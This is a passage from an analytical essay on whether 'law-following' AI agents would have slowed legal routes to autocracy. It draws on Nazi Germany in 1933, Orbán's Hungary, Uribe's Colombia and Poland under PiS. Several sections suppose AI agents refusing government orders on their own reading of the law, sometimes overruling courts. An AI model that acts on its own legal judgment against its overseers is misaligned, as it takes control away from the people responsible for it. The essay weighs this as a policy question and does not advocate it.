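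The warnings failed partly because Hitler's opponents did not trust each other. According to the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a left-wing German foundation, the Communist leadership had treated the Social Democrats as a worse danger than Hitler, which ruled out the common front that some smaller left-wing parties wanted. The Centre Party kept its distance from both. On 20 March its leaders agreed to avoid appearing to sympathise with detained Social Democrats, in case the charges of complicity with the Communists proved true. On 23 March the Centre abstained when the Social Democrats moved for the release of ten of their arrested deputies. The Centre's behaviour closely fits Weingast's model, in which a ruler survives by attacking one group while the others stay quiet.

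The other reason is that the clearest warning, the text of the bill, appeared on day 50, three weeks after the Fire Decree had taken away the right to protest against it. On the day the bill came out, Bolz wrote to his wife that it went beyond everything he had expected and that whatever his party did would be disastrous.

### What law-following agents would have refused

SA men beat, kidnapped and murdered opponents during these months, and set up their own camps. These were crimes under German law throughout, and no agent built to follow the law would have taken part. But the SA was a private army, so a rule requiring the government to use law-following agents would not have covered it until 22 February, when Göring began to enrol its men as auxiliary police in Prussia. Law-following police might have arrested SA men instead of standing by, which could have mattered a good deal. In many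 cases they would have had to stop on 21 March, when a presidential decree granted an amnesty for offences committed in the struggle for the "national uprising".

Detention is harder to judge. The Fire Decree gave the police a legal basis for detaining people, but it didn't cover the SA's private prisons. Its preamble limited its purpose to defence against Communist violence, so an agent could have refused to use it against Catholics or liberals. That refusal might not have lasted, because in 1935 a high court in Berlin upheld the decree's use against a Catholic group, on the theory that anything that divided Germans helped Communism. An agent that settled doubtful questions by predicting how courts would rule would have come to accept such uses.

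Historians disagree about whether the exclusion of the Communist deputies was legal. German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted* calls it illegal. Konrad Repgen, in an essay that Morsey excerpts, argues that it was formally correct because a deputy's immunity from arrest began only when the new Reichstag first met on 21 March. Before then, the police could detain deputies under the Fire Decree and hold them until the Reichstag voted for their release. With the Communists locked up, the Nazis alone had a majority and could prevent that vote. If Repgen is right, law-following police would have made the arrests that changed the balance of votes in the Reichstag.

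Law-following AI agents would at least have had grounds to question the motive for the arrests. On 9 March, Frick told an audience that more useful work in concentration camps would keep the Communists from attending the Reichstag. Keeping legislators from a vote is a different purpose from preventing violence. An agent would have had to look beyond the arrest order to notice this.

With law-following agents, the law would have protected some people even after Hitler had full power to change it. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, SS squads murdered dozens of people, including the SA's leaders and a former chancellor. On 3 July the cabinet passed a one-sentence law declaring the killings lawful. Law-following agents would have refused to shoot until such a law was in force, and the Enabling Act required the government to publish its laws. Publishing this one on 29 June would have warned the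 victims. A vaguer law, passed months earlier, might have authorized the killings without warning them.

Human officials sometimes held back for reasons other than the law. In his first days as chancellor, Hitler raised the possibility of using the army against unrest. His defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, dismissed it because soldiers were trained to fight foreign enemies. Article 48 let the president use the army at home, so a law-following agent might have had no reason to share Blomberg's reluctance.

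### Whether the Enabling Act was valid

An agent's duty to obey the laws that followed would have depended on whether the Enabling Act was valid. Gotthard Jasper, another historian in Morsey's collection, says it was not. He points to flaws in how it was passed, because under the prevailing reading of the Weimar constitution a correct procedure could change anything, and even set up a dictatorship. Arrests had left the Reichstag incomplete, and armed men in the chamber limited the deputies' freedom to decide. The Reichsrat was improperly composed because commissioners whom the new rulers had installed sat in place of the states' elected governments. Hans-Ulrich Thamer agrees, and adds that the government soon broke the guarantees in the act itself.

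In another irregularity, Göring announced the Reichstag's legal membership as 566, leaving out the Communists' 81 seats, although no law had yet abolished them. The mistake did not affect the outcome. With 538 members voting, the house had its quorum on either count, and 444 votes was more than two thirds even of all 647 members. The case against the act therefore rests mainly on the threats and the Reichsrat.

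The later laws were also legally questionable. The Enabling Act protected the Reichsrat as an institution and left the president's powers untouched, yet the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934 and merged the presidency with the chancellorship that August. Hitler's lawyers could cite the Reichstag's unanimous vote on 30 January 1934 to let the cabinet make new constitutional law. But that Reichstag was elected from a single list of candidates, after the government had banned every party except the Nazis.

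A careful agent could thus have found good reasons to stop obeying in March 1933, and more by August 1934, but it would have been almost alone in finding them. German courts applied the Enabling Act, and leading constitutional lawyers wrote commentaries on it. An agent that deferred to the courts would have obeyed, while one that trusted its own reading of the law might have refused, overruling the courts on a question that historians still argue about.

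### How legal form helped afterwards

Hitler told the Reichstag on 23 March that he was asking for something he could have taken anyway. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that the Nazis were now masters of the Reich "constitutionally" as well. They valued legal form partly because they needed the civil service, the courts and the army, most of whose members were not Nazis. An official who would have hesitated to serve a coup could tell himself he was carrying out a law that two thirds of parliament had approved. The State Party's deputies similarly defended their votes by saying they had prevented a break with legality at the centre of government.

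Scholars disagree about how much this mattered to officials. Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who had been a minister of justice in the 1920s, argued in 1946 that German lawyers' habit of treating any properly enacted statute as binding had left them defenceless against laws that were themselves criminal. Later legal historians found that many judges had done more than the statutes required. These judges disliked the republic and stretched old laws to suit the new government before it had rewritten them. Fear and ambition also played a part. The civil service law of 7 April 1933, which the cabinet made under the Enabling Act, let the government remove officials and judges it did not trust. Hitler had told Kaas only 16 days earlier that he would leave judges' tenure alone.

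Law-following agents would do better than the judges later historians describe, since they would not volunteer to stretch the law. But their designers intend something very close to Radbruch's obedient lawyer. Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer who practised in Berlin until 1938, observed that two systems operated side by side under Hitler. Ordinary courts went on enforcing contracts and collecting debts according to the law, while the political police did as they liked. Law-following agents could have run the ordinary system, which the dictatorship needed to keep the economy going, without ever receiving an illegal order. They would have had more orders to refuse in the political police, at least until 1936, when a Prussian law barred administrative courts from reviewing the secret police's decisions.

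## Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hitler's coalition fell well short of two thirds of the Reichstag and used arrests, threats and promises to make up the difference. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in parliament in a free election in April 2010 and replaced the constitution within a year. Orbán governed for 16 years, until he lost the election of April 2026. Day counts in this section run from the second round of the 2010 election.

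| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2010 | 0 | Fidesz and its ally win 263 of 386 seats |
| 5 July 2010 | 71 | Parliament repeals the four-fifths rule on preparing a new constitution |
| November 2010 | about 200 | Parliament limits the Constitutional Court's power over budget and tax laws |
| 14 March 2011 | 323 | Government deputies table a new constitution |
| 18 April 2011 | 358 | Parliament adopts it |
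| 1 January 2012 | 616 | It takes effect, and the retirement age for judges falls from 70 to 62 |
| 16 July 2012 | 813 | The Constitutional Court strikes down the new retirement age |
| 6 November 2012 | 926 | The EU's Court of Justice rules against it too |
| 11 March 2013 | 1,051 | The Fourth Amendment overrides rulings of the Constitutional Court |
| 12 April 2026 | 5,831 | Fidesz loses an election |

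### Two thirds of the seats from one election

Hungary's electoral law dated from 1990 and favoured the largest party, so that it could form a stable government. Voters filled 176 seats in single-member districts, and party lists supplied the rest. In 2010 Fidesz shared a list with the Christian Democrats, a satellite party that always voted with it. Together they won 52.7 percent of the list vote and 68.1 percent of the seats, five seats more than the 258 needed for a two-thirds majority.

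Kovács and Tóth explain in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* (2011) that those 258 votes could change any part of the constitution. The country had no upper house, and an amendment needed neither a referendum nor the approval of a later parliament. The coalition cost was therefore close to zero from the first day. The party that won power in Poland in 2015 never had this option because it lacked a supermajority. Hungarian voters had not clearly agreed to a new constitution. Scheppele (2013) testified to a US government commission that Fidesz never said during the campaign that it would change the whole constitutional system.

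One rule could have forced Fidesz to find partners. In the 1990s, another coalition with two thirds of the seats had limited its own power by amending the constitution to require a four-fifths majority in parliament to set the rules for preparing a new constitution. In 2010 that meant 309 votes, and Fidesz was 46 short. Only the Socialists or the far-right party Jobbik had enough deputies to close the gap alone.

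But the four-fifths rule did not cover its own repeal, and on day 71 Fidesz removed it with an ordinary two-thirds vote. The political theorist Andrew Arato objected that a two-thirds vote cannot remove a four-fifths requirement. His argument is reasonable, but it had no effect because no institution acted on it.

### Limiting the Constitutional Court

Parliament amended the old constitution ten times in about half a year, and twelve times in Fidesz's first year by Scheppele's count. Some changes were minor, but others gave Fidesz control over appointments that had needed wider agreement. The committee that nominated constitutional judges used to have one member from each party in parliament. Fidesz replaced it with one whose seats were divided in proportion to each party's seats in parliament, which let Fidesz nominate judges without other parties' support.

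The court was the main check on a Hungarian government, since a majority in parliament controlled nearly everything else. It first clashed with Fidesz over a 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public employees, retroactive to the start of 2010. The judges unanimously struck it down. Fidesz responded by proposing an amendment that would have removed taxes, pensions and several other subjects from the court's jurisdiction. Academics and the public protested, the court issued its own statement, and the government withdrew the proposal.

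A second version would have let the court find a budget or tax law unconstitutional but not annul it. The version that passed in November 2010 stopped the court from even reviewing such laws, except on a few grounds such as human dignity and the protection of personal data. Kovács and Tóth observe that the list left out property rights, which the court had often relied on to annul financial laws. The protests had narrowed the amendment, but the court still lost the power that mattered most to the government.

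The tax shows how briefly a court ruling can delay a government. After the first annulment, Fidesz amended the constitution to allow the tax and passed it again. In 2011 the court annulled the retroactive part a second time, this time on grounds of human dignity. Parliament approved a replacement two days later.

### A new constitution in 35 days

A parliamentary committee with members from every party began work on a new constitution on 20 July 2010. The opposition left after parliament limited the court's powers in November. Parliament later downgraded the committee's paper to background material, and three politicians from the governing side drafted the text. The government also sent a questionnaire to every citizen. About 900,000 people returned it, but officials were still processing the answers when deputies introduced the draft in parliament.

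Parliament adopted the constitution, called the Fundamental Law, 35 days after receiving the text and set aside nine days for debate. The Socialists and Greens walked out before the vote and Jobbik voted against, according to BBC News' *Hungary's new constitution 'puts democracy at risk'*. A walkout might have denied the government a quorum in the Reichstag of 1933, but it could not do so in Budapest because Fidesz and its ally had two thirds of all the members.

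Scheppele describes two procedures that shortened debate on other laws. Government bills had to go through public consultation but bills from individual deputies did not, so Fidesz had deputies introduce many of the most important bills. Parliament also adopted a rule that let a two-thirds majority end debate on any subject. Constitutional amendments often went from proposal to enactment in a few weeks.

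Almost a year passed between the election and the adoption of the constitution, but the legal requirement caused little of this delay. Fidesz spent most of that time weakening the court and writing the text, and nothing in Hungarian law required the party to wait. The constitution took effect 258 days after its adoption, which gave opponents time to challenge it before the old rules lapsed.

### What the warnings achieved

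Following the legal process exposed the takeover much more than it delayed it. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, visited Budapest a week before deputies tabled the draft constitution. Hungary's government had asked the commission three legal questions but had not shown it the text. The commission's *Opinion on Three Legal Questions* (2011), published in late March about three weeks before the vote, called the tight schedule a serious source of concern, but the schedule did not change.

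The Venice Commission published its full assessment, *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011), in June, two months after parliament adopted the constitution. It objected above all to "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two thirds of the members present. The constitution mentioned them more than 50 times, including for taxes, pensions and family policy. The commission argued that the more policies a government protects in this way, the less future elections can change.

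Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012) similarly argue in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* that Fidesz had freed itself from nearly all checks while placing loyalists in long-term posts from which they could block later governments. For example, the chief prosecutor now served nine years and would stay on if parliament could not elect a successor by a two-thirds majority.

On 2 January 2012, tens of thousands of Hungarians also protested outside the opera house in Budapest, where the government was celebrating the new constitution. Fidesz had been losing support since the election, but no other party was gaining, and in some polls half of voters or more favoured none. Scheppele, who had studied Hungarian constitutional law for almost twenty years, told the US commission that even Hungarian lawyers could not keep up with the law. When a government publishes thousands of pages of new law, few people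 will understand what it is doing, even though it is acting in public.

Pressure from abroad won some concessions, but none of them took control of the institutions away from Fidesz. In early 2011 the European Commission, the EU's executive, got the government to soften its new media law. In July 2013 the European Parliament adopted a report criticizing Hungary by 370 votes to 248, although parties of the right held a slight majority there. Two months later Hungary ended the power of the head of its new National Judicial Office to move cases from one court to another.

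The Constitutional Court's rulings lasted only as long as Fidesz tolerated them. In December 2012 the court annulled a set of "transitional provisions" that Fidesz had attached to the constitution. Within three months the Fourth Amendment wrote those provisions into the constitution itself, according to The Orange Files' *Amendments to the Fundamental Law*. The same amendment barred the court from judging the content of any future amendment, which removed its last legal means of objecting.

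### The judges who won their case

In April 2011, shortly before the final vote on the constitution, Fidesz added a rule that judges must retire at the general pension age. This lowered their age limit from 70, where it had been since 1869, to 62. About 274 judges, a tenth of the total, would have to leave during 2012. They included four of the five presidents of appeals courts and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges, according to *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges* (Halmai 2017).

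The Hungarian government cut the age limit for judges by eight years at once, even though it was about to raise the general pension age from 62 to 65 gradually, over eight years. It presented the cut as pension policy. The government's *The retirement of judges* compares the cut to a French scheme and denies that it altered the basic rules of the judicial system. A reader who knew little about the courts might well have accepted that explanation.

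Opponents had plenty of warning. Eleven days before parliament adopted the constitution, court presidents wrote to Orbán, the country's president and the speaker, telling them how many judges the rule would remove. The letter came 450 days before 30 June 2012, the date by which judges already over 62 had to leave office.

The institutions that could have helped the judges were slow to act. Until the end of 2011, anyone could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, and the court already had a petition against this one. Scheppele (2012) argues in *How to Evade the Constitution* that the court could have struck the rule down before any judge left. Instead, it let its power to hear that petition lapse. Dismissed judges then filed their own complaints, and the court could have suspended the law while it considered them, but did not.

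The Constitutional Court ruled on 16 July 2012, 16 days after the deadline. The judges split seven to seven, and the court president's vote broke the tie. All seven Fidesz appointees voted to keep the rule. The other seven judges held that it had been void from 1 January because such a sudden change violated judicial independence.

By then 228 judges had gone. President János Áder had signed the dismissals of the other 46 nine days earlier, and the court did not reverse any of the dismissals. Orbán said, "The system remains." The head of the National Judicial Office, a close friend of his family, told the dismissed judges to try the labour courts. A few days later she assured their replacements that they would keep their posts whatever the labour courts decided. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Mandatory retirement of judges* reports that about 150 judges sued and that they won the first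 three cases.

The EU acted faster than usual but was still late. The European Commission opened proceedings 16 days after the rule lowering judges' retirement age took effect. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), an expedited procedure cut the case to five months. The court found unlawful age discrimination on 6 November, more than four months after most of the judges had left. Hungary then adopted a gentler rule, and the European Commission (2013) closed its case. Halmai concludes that none of the rulings really returned the dismissed judges to their original positions.

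The rulings did let some judges who would have turned 62 after 2012 keep their posts, so even a slow remedy helped those the government had not yet reached. This mattered little to Fidesz, because the most senior judges were the oldest and had gone first.

András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had criticised the government's plans for the courts, and the new constitution ended his term three and a half years early. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2014 and again in a final judgment in 2016, but it could only award him money, not reinstate him.

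### Elections under the new rules

Fidesz cut parliament to 199 seats and wrote a new electoral law that also gave a party a bonus for its national list in each district it won. Fidesz won the next three elections.

| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Seats | Seats above two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 5 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 0 |
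| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 0 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 2 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 8 |

In 2014 Fidesz won fewer than half of the votes but exactly the number of seats it needed to change the constitution. With no seats to spare, it lost its two-thirds majority through by-elections in 2015 and again needed votes from other parties. The Orange Files' *The Constitutional Court* describes how Fidesz relied on a small green party in November 2016 to elect four constitutional judges. In the same month an amendment against EU refugee quotas failed by two votes because Jobbik withheld its support.

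Fidesz regained its two-thirds majority at the 2018 election and passed a similar amendment that June. Needing votes from outside the party had delayed the amendment by about a year and a half. In 2020 the death of a deputy put the supermajority at risk again. Fidesz won the by-election that October by 1,487 votes, and so kept the power to rewrite the constitution.

Lacking a two-thirds majority hindered Fidesz far less in 2016 than it would have in 2010. Fidesz could not make new constitutional changes alone, but its earlier ones stayed in force, and the cardinal laws now protected its policies from other parties. After 2020 the government also ruled largely by decree, under states of emergency that it justified first by the pandemic and then by the war in Ukraine.

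The EU's strongest measures came late in this period. In September 2018 the European Parliament triggered the procedure that can suspend a member state's voting rights, but the other governments never suspended Hungary's. In December 2022 they froze about 6.3 billion euros of Hungary's funding, twelve years after Fidesz began changing the constitution.

### The defeat of 2026 and what followed

Péter Magyar, who beat Orbán, came from inside Orbán's system. The former husband of a Fidesz justice minister, he broke with the party in February 2024 during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. He took over Tisza, a little-known party, and it overtook Fidesz in the polls. Most of the older opposition parties withdrew from the 2026 election to avoid splitting the vote. The Socialists called the electoral system "legalised cheating" and argued that only a single strong challenger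 could overcome it.

On 12 April 2026, with turnout at 79 percent, Tisza won 53.2 percent of the list vote, almost the same share as Fidesz had won in 2010. The bonuses for the largest party now went to Tisza. Orbán conceded that night.

Magyar took office on 9 May and began to amend the constitution within weeks. *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, describes the first change, in June, which limits prime ministers to eight years in office and counts past terms, so Orbán cannot return to the post. On 13 July, 65 days after Magyar took office, parliament passed an amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had installed. The same amendment introduced age limits for constitutional judges, as ntv reports in *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). The government had formally proposed removing Sulyok about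 a week earlier.

András Baka, the judge who lost his post as head of the Supreme Court in 2012, is now Hungary's president. By August the government had also suspended the normal operation of public broadcasting. Heitzer's *Ungarn* (2026) describes Magyar as dismantling Orbán's system with Orbán's own tools. Tisza plans to give up one of those tools, the current electoral system. In July it was preparing a more proportional one so that no single party could easily win a constitutional majority again, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026).

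All of this depended on the size of Tisza's victory. With nine fewer seats, Tisza could still have governed, but it would have needed help from Fidesz or the far right to amend the constitution, replace the president or change a cardinal law. Even with its supermajority, it can remove officials much faster than it can rebuild a newspaper market or train a generation of judges.

### Whether the elections count for the defenders

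Defenders of law-following AI could fairly say that Hungary's resistance window never closed. Orbán kept to the legal route, which left elections in place, and voters removed him in one of them. A long window is most valuable when it includes several elections. If opponents had a one in four chance of winning each election, they would have a 68 percent chance of winning at least one of four.

But the need to change the law does not explain why Hungary kept holding elections. Hitler also became dictator largely by legal means, and Germany's last multi-party election under his rule came five weeks after his appointment. Fidesz had the votes to change Hungary's electoral system far more than it did. Its restraint probably owed more to EU membership, the money and trade that came with it, and Orbán's wish to rule as an elected leader. A government without those reasons for restraint might pass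 the same amendments and never hold a fourth election.

The law may have mattered more on election night. A leader who has just lost has little time to legislate, so refusing to leave usually means breaking the law with the help of police and election officials. Law-following agents in those jobs would not have helped the leader do this. But Hungary's old parliament, where Fidesz had 135 seats, legally continued until the new one met 27 days later. It could have passed a last constitutional amendment in that time but did not.

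The defenders also have to account for the harm done during the wait. For 16 years Fidesz chose the judges, the prosecutors and the media regulator, and by 2022 the European Parliament no longer considered Hungary a full democracy. Magyar's victory is some evidence that a legal takeover can be reversed. But it followed a scandal and a defection that nobody could have planned in 2010, so it is only weak evidence that opponents elsewhere should expect the same result.

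### What law-following agents would have refused

A law-following agent would have had grounds to refuse very little of what Fidesz did between 2010 and 2013. Deputies passed the laws themselves, and the officials who carried them out did ordinary administrative work. An agent could have published the repeal of the four-fifths rule, paid the new constitutional judges and processed the retirement papers.

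An agent that accepted Arato's argument might have treated the repeal, and therefore the whole new constitution, as invalid, but one that predicted how courts would rule would have complied with the new constitution. When the Constitutional Court struck down the 98 percent tax, it accepted the recent amendment behind the tax without asking whether parliament had been entitled to pass it.

Agents would have had more orders to refuse after a court ruling. Tax agents would have stopped collecting the severance tax when the court annulled it, although after the second ruling they would have had only two days before parliament approved a replacement. Agents might have had longer in the judges' case. The last 46 judges were still at work on 16 July 2012, and most were due to leave at the end of the year under a law that the court had just declared void. An agent at the National Judicial Office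 should at least have questioned whether it could lawfully remove them. But the president's dismissal orders were still formally in force, so even a refusal to remove the judges would have been open to dispute.

EU law would have given law-following AI a stronger basis for refusal than Hungarian law, because Orbán could not change EU law without the agreement of other countries. National authorities in the EU must set aside national laws that conflict with EU law, and the EU's ban on age discrimination at work was already in force when parliament lowered the judges' retirement age. An agent that followed this rule could have refused to process the retirements from the start, six months before the first deadline. It would have needed some confidence in its reading of EU law, since the Court of Justice later accepted that the government's stated aims were legitimate and objected only to the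 means. Even so, this is probably the best case for law-following AI in Hungary.

Law-following agents would have done less to prevent surveillance. In 2021 journalists revealed that the Israeli spyware Pegasus had been used against Hungarian reporters and lawyers. Hungarian law let the justice minister approve surveillance for national security without a judge, and the country's data protection authority later found that the operations had been lawful. An agent that followed only Hungarian statutes would therefore have installed the spyware. An agent that gave weight to human rights treaties might have refused, because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2016 that this system violated the right to privacy.

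Law-following agents could also have made Orbán's system harder to undo. If Tisza had won only a bare majority in 2026, the cardinal laws would have remained in force, and the president, the chief prosecutor and the constitutional judges would have kept their posts and powers. Agents throughout the state would have obeyed these officials where the law required it, and would have refused to help the new government bypass the law. They would have had no legal reason to treat the rules Fidesz had written to protect itself differently from any others.

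## Colombia, Poland and El Salvador: what votes and courts decide

Fidesz had enough votes to rewrite Hungary's constitution on its own. Álvaro Uribe, president of Colombia from 2002 to 2010, had majorities in Congress but faced a court he didn't control. Poland's Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, had a narrow majority, never enough to amend the constitution. Nayib Bukele's party in El Salvador won two thirds of the seats in 2021 and replaced the country's constitutional judges on the new parliament's first day. Uribe left office when his second term ended, Law and Justice lost an election, and Bukele is running for a third term in February 2027.

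### Uribe's attempt at a third term

Colombia's constitution limited presidents to one term until Uribe's allies amended it. Congress approved the amendment in December 2004, the Constitutional Court upheld it in October 2005, and Uribe won again in 2006. Two years later the Supreme Court found that a legislator had taken a bribe to help the amendment pass, according to JURIST's *Colombia constitutional court strikes down Uribe third term referendum law* (2010). The amendment stayed in force, so Uribe kept the benefit of a crime that had helped him assemble the coalition he needed.

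Uribe's supporters collected signatures for a referendum to allow him a third term. About 14.6 percent of registered voters signed, almost three times the required 5 percent. The House of Representatives approved the plan in December 2008, the Senate approved a different version in May 2009, and Congress settled on a text that September. That text, Law 1354, would have asked voters whether someone who had served two terms could serve one more.

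The Constitutional Court had to review the law before it could go to voters. The review took 171 days and ended 93 days before the presidential election of 30 May 2010. Opponents could follow much of it. In January the Inspector General, whose advice does not bind the court, backed the referendum. In early February the press leaked that Humberto Sierra Porto, the judge in charge of the case, took the opposite view, according to Global Voices' *Colombia* (2010). *Flash Report*, a commentary from the University of British Columbia, describes people following the news by radio and guessing the vote count as if it were a football score. On 26 February the court struck the law down by 7 votes to 2. It had allowed Uribe's second term by the same margin, according to I-CONnect's *Colombian Judges Stop Álvaro Uribe's Reelection Plans* (2010).

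Most of the court's reasons concerned procedure. Its own summary, *Comunicado No. 9* (Corte Constitucional, 2010), lists them:

- The signature campaign spent more than six times the legal limit and took single donations of up to almost thirty times the limit.
- Congress took up the bill without a certificate from the national registrar that the campaign had respected those limits.
- The petition had asked to let a president return after sitting out a term. A Senate committee changed this to an immediate third term after the House had finished its debates, so the new text went through only two of the four debates it needed.
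- The House met in special session at five past midnight on 17 December 2008, but the decree that summoned it did not appear in the official gazette until 6.20 that evening.
- Five representatives voted against their own party's binding instructions.

The judges also applied a doctrine they had developed since 2003, under which Congress and voters may amend the constitution but not replace it. They found that the law damaged several of the constitution's basic principles, including the separation of powers and regular changes of president.

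### Why Uribe complied

Uribe accepted the ruling that evening. According to Colombia Reports' *Uribe*, he said he did so because Colombia was a democracy with independent institutions whose decisions people must respect. He handed over the presidency on 7 August 2010.

He may have meant it, but he also had practical reasons to comply. He could not appeal the ruling, and the election was three months away. To defy the court, he would have needed election officials he did not command to hold a referendum the court had just forbidden, or to print his name on ballots illegally.

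Uribe also had little to lose by giving way. A leader who expects a friendly successor has much less reason to fight than one who expects prison. Juan Manuel Santos, Uribe's former defence minister, narrowly led a poll of possible successors with 13 percent, according to AS/COA's *Colombian Court Blocks Third Term for Uribe*. Santos later won the run-off with 69 percent.

Uribe did not control the court either. Colombia's Senate elects the nine constitutional judges for eight-year terms, and the president proposes candidates for only three of the seats. The only two judges who voted for the referendum came from Uribe's lists, but the third judge from his lists voted against it.

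Colombia is the defenders' strongest case because the law stopped a leader whom voters would probably have kept. MercoPress's *Colombian president Uribe remains opinion polls favourite for May 30 election* (2010) reported that Uribe led the polls less than four weeks before the ruling. His supporters had to act in public for more than a year and then persuade judges who were free to refuse. It is hard to say how much his own restraint contributed, since he never tested whether officials would obey an order to ignore the court.

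Law-following agents might have helped Uribe in one respect. Agents keeping the campaign's accounts would have refused the oversized donations, but the campaign had so many spare signatures that it might still have succeeded without that money. Agents in Congress would have asked for the missing certificate and waited for publication in the gazette. The court would then have had far fewer procedural flaws to cite, and might have had to rest its decision mainly on the doctrine against replacing the constitution, which seven judges might not have agreed to do.

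Law-following agents would have done more good in Colombia's intelligence service. In February 2009 the magazine *Semana* revealed that the DAS, an agency that reported to the president, had illegally tapped the phones of Supreme Court judges, journalists and opposition politicians. The Supreme Court later convicted the agency's former director and Uribe's former chief of staff. Law-following agents would have refused to do this work. If AI henchmen had done it instead, fewer people would have been able to tell a magazine about it.

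### Poland's fight over seats on the Tribunal

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won 37.6 percent of the vote in October 2015, which gave it 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. It also controlled the Senate, and President Andrzej Duda came from the party. But amending the constitution takes two thirds of the Sejm, or 307 votes if everyone attends, and PiS was 72 short. It therefore had to weaken the Constitutional Tribunal, which can annul laws, without changing the constitution.

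In May 2015, two days after Duda led the first round of the presidential election, a Sejm committee received a proposal to let the outgoing parliament fill five of the Tribunal's fifteen seats. Two of those seats would not fall vacant until December, after the parliamentary election. The majority, led by PiS's opponent Civic Platform, passed the proposal and elected all five judges on 8 October. The Tribunal later held that three of the judges' elections were valid and two were not. PiS could therefore present its next steps as repairs, with some justification for those two seats.

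*The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015-2016* (Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed, 2016), a chronology from the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw, sets out these steps. Duda refused to take the oath of office from any of the five. On 25 November the new Sejm declared their elections void, which no Sejm had done before. On 30 November the Tribunal asked the Sejm to wait for its ruling before electing any judges. Two days later the Sejm elected five judges of its own, under provisions not due to take effect until 4 December. Duda swore in four of them overnight. Later on 3 December, the Tribunal ruled that he had to swear in the three validly elected judges from October, but he never did.

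PiS also passed two laws on the Tribunal by ordinary majority. The first went from bill to presidential signature in seven days. The Tribunal had no doubt that the Sejm had broken its own rules of procedure, but it could not decide whether this made the law unconstitutional. Such a ruling required at least nine judges, and only eight could sit because there were empty seats and two judges had asked to step aside. Duda had helped to protect the law from review by leaving judges unsworn.

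The second law took 13 days to enact and came into force on the day of its publication, 28 December. It raised the full bench from 9 judges to 13 and required a two-thirds majority for rulings. Most cases would have to wait three or six months for a hearing, and the Tribunal would have to hear them in the order they arrived. From January the Tribunal had 12 working judges, so to form a full bench it would have had to admit at least one of the three judges PiS had elected to seats that others already held.

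### Rulings that the government would not publish

A ruling of Poland's Tribunal takes effect when the government publishes it. The constitution requires the government to publish rulings at once, but does not provide for anyone else to do so. The government held back the ruling of 3 December for almost two weeks. When the Tribunal struck down the second law on 9 March 2016, Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the ruling.

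Her government argued that there was no ruling to publish because the Tribunal had not followed the second law's rules when it made the decision. By this argument, the Tribunal had to obey the new rules before it could judge them. A deputy justice minister compared the session to judges meeting for espresso and cookies. The Tribunal kept working under the older rules and issued more than 20 more rulings by the summer, but the government published none of them before August.

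People who objected had little success. Prosecutors in Warsaw received 100 complaints in March about the refusal to publish, and at the end of April they declined to investigate. A law that took effect in early March had made the justice minister head of the prosecution service. The Supreme Court did tell other courts to treat the unpublished rulings as valid, according to bne IntelliNews' *Poland's Supreme Court stands up to government in constitutional dispute*. This preserved part of the Tribunal's authority for a few months. When the term of the Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, ended in December 2016, Duda replaced him with Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges PiS had elected a year earlier. PiS had taken about 14 months to gain control of the Tribunal.

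### What law-following agents could have refused in Poland

Law-following agents would have had more to refuse in Poland than in Hungary, because PiS broke rules it lacked the votes to change. Agents on the Sejm's staff could have refused to prepare an election of judges under provisions not yet in force. Agents at the official journal could have refused to publish the resolutions of 25 November, since the law gave no basis for doing so. The Sejm could have voted anyway, but its decisions would have looked less routine.

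Szydło's refusal to publish rulings shows a limit of relying on law-following AI. She blocked the rulings by not acting, so she didn't have to give an illegal order. If an agent had published every ruling on arrival, she would have had to order it to stop. It would have refused, and the ruling would have taken effect. But if the agent had needed her approval each time, she could have blocked a ruling by not responding. The benefit therefore depends on how a government sets up its agents as well as on what they will refuse. Duda's refusal to swear in the judges raises the same difficulty, and no agent could have sworn them in for him.

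An agent would also have had to decide whether the Tribunal's rulings were law. One that deferred to the ordinary courts would probably have followed the Supreme Court and applied the unpublished rulings. With thousands of such agents in tax offices and ministries, the refusal to publish might have had almost no effect during 2016.

But the same agents would later have helped PiS's side. The government that replaced PiS regards the Tribunal as compromised and also refuses to publish the Tribunal's rulings. By September 2025, 46 were unpublished, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court rules against government's practice of not publishing its rulings* (2025). That month the Tribunal ruled that its decisions could not depend on publication by the prime minister. In November 2026 three chambers of the Supreme Court, which now includes judges appointed under PiS's contested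 reforms, agreed that unpublished rulings are valid, as Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026) reports. An agent that followed the Supreme Court throughout would have enforced the Tribunal's rulings against PiS in 2016 and would now enforce the rulings of a Tribunal that PiS had filled.

### The vetoes of 2017 and the defeat of 2023

In July 2017 PiS turned to the ordinary courts. One bill would have removed every Supreme Court judge except those the justice minister chose to keep. A second would have let parliament choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. A third let the minister replace the heads of the lower courts. The Supreme Court bill had its first hearing in the Sejm on 18 July and passed the Senate four days later. Tens of thousands of people protested, according to Amnesty International (2017),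 and the EU threatened to start the procedure that can suspend a member state's voting rights.

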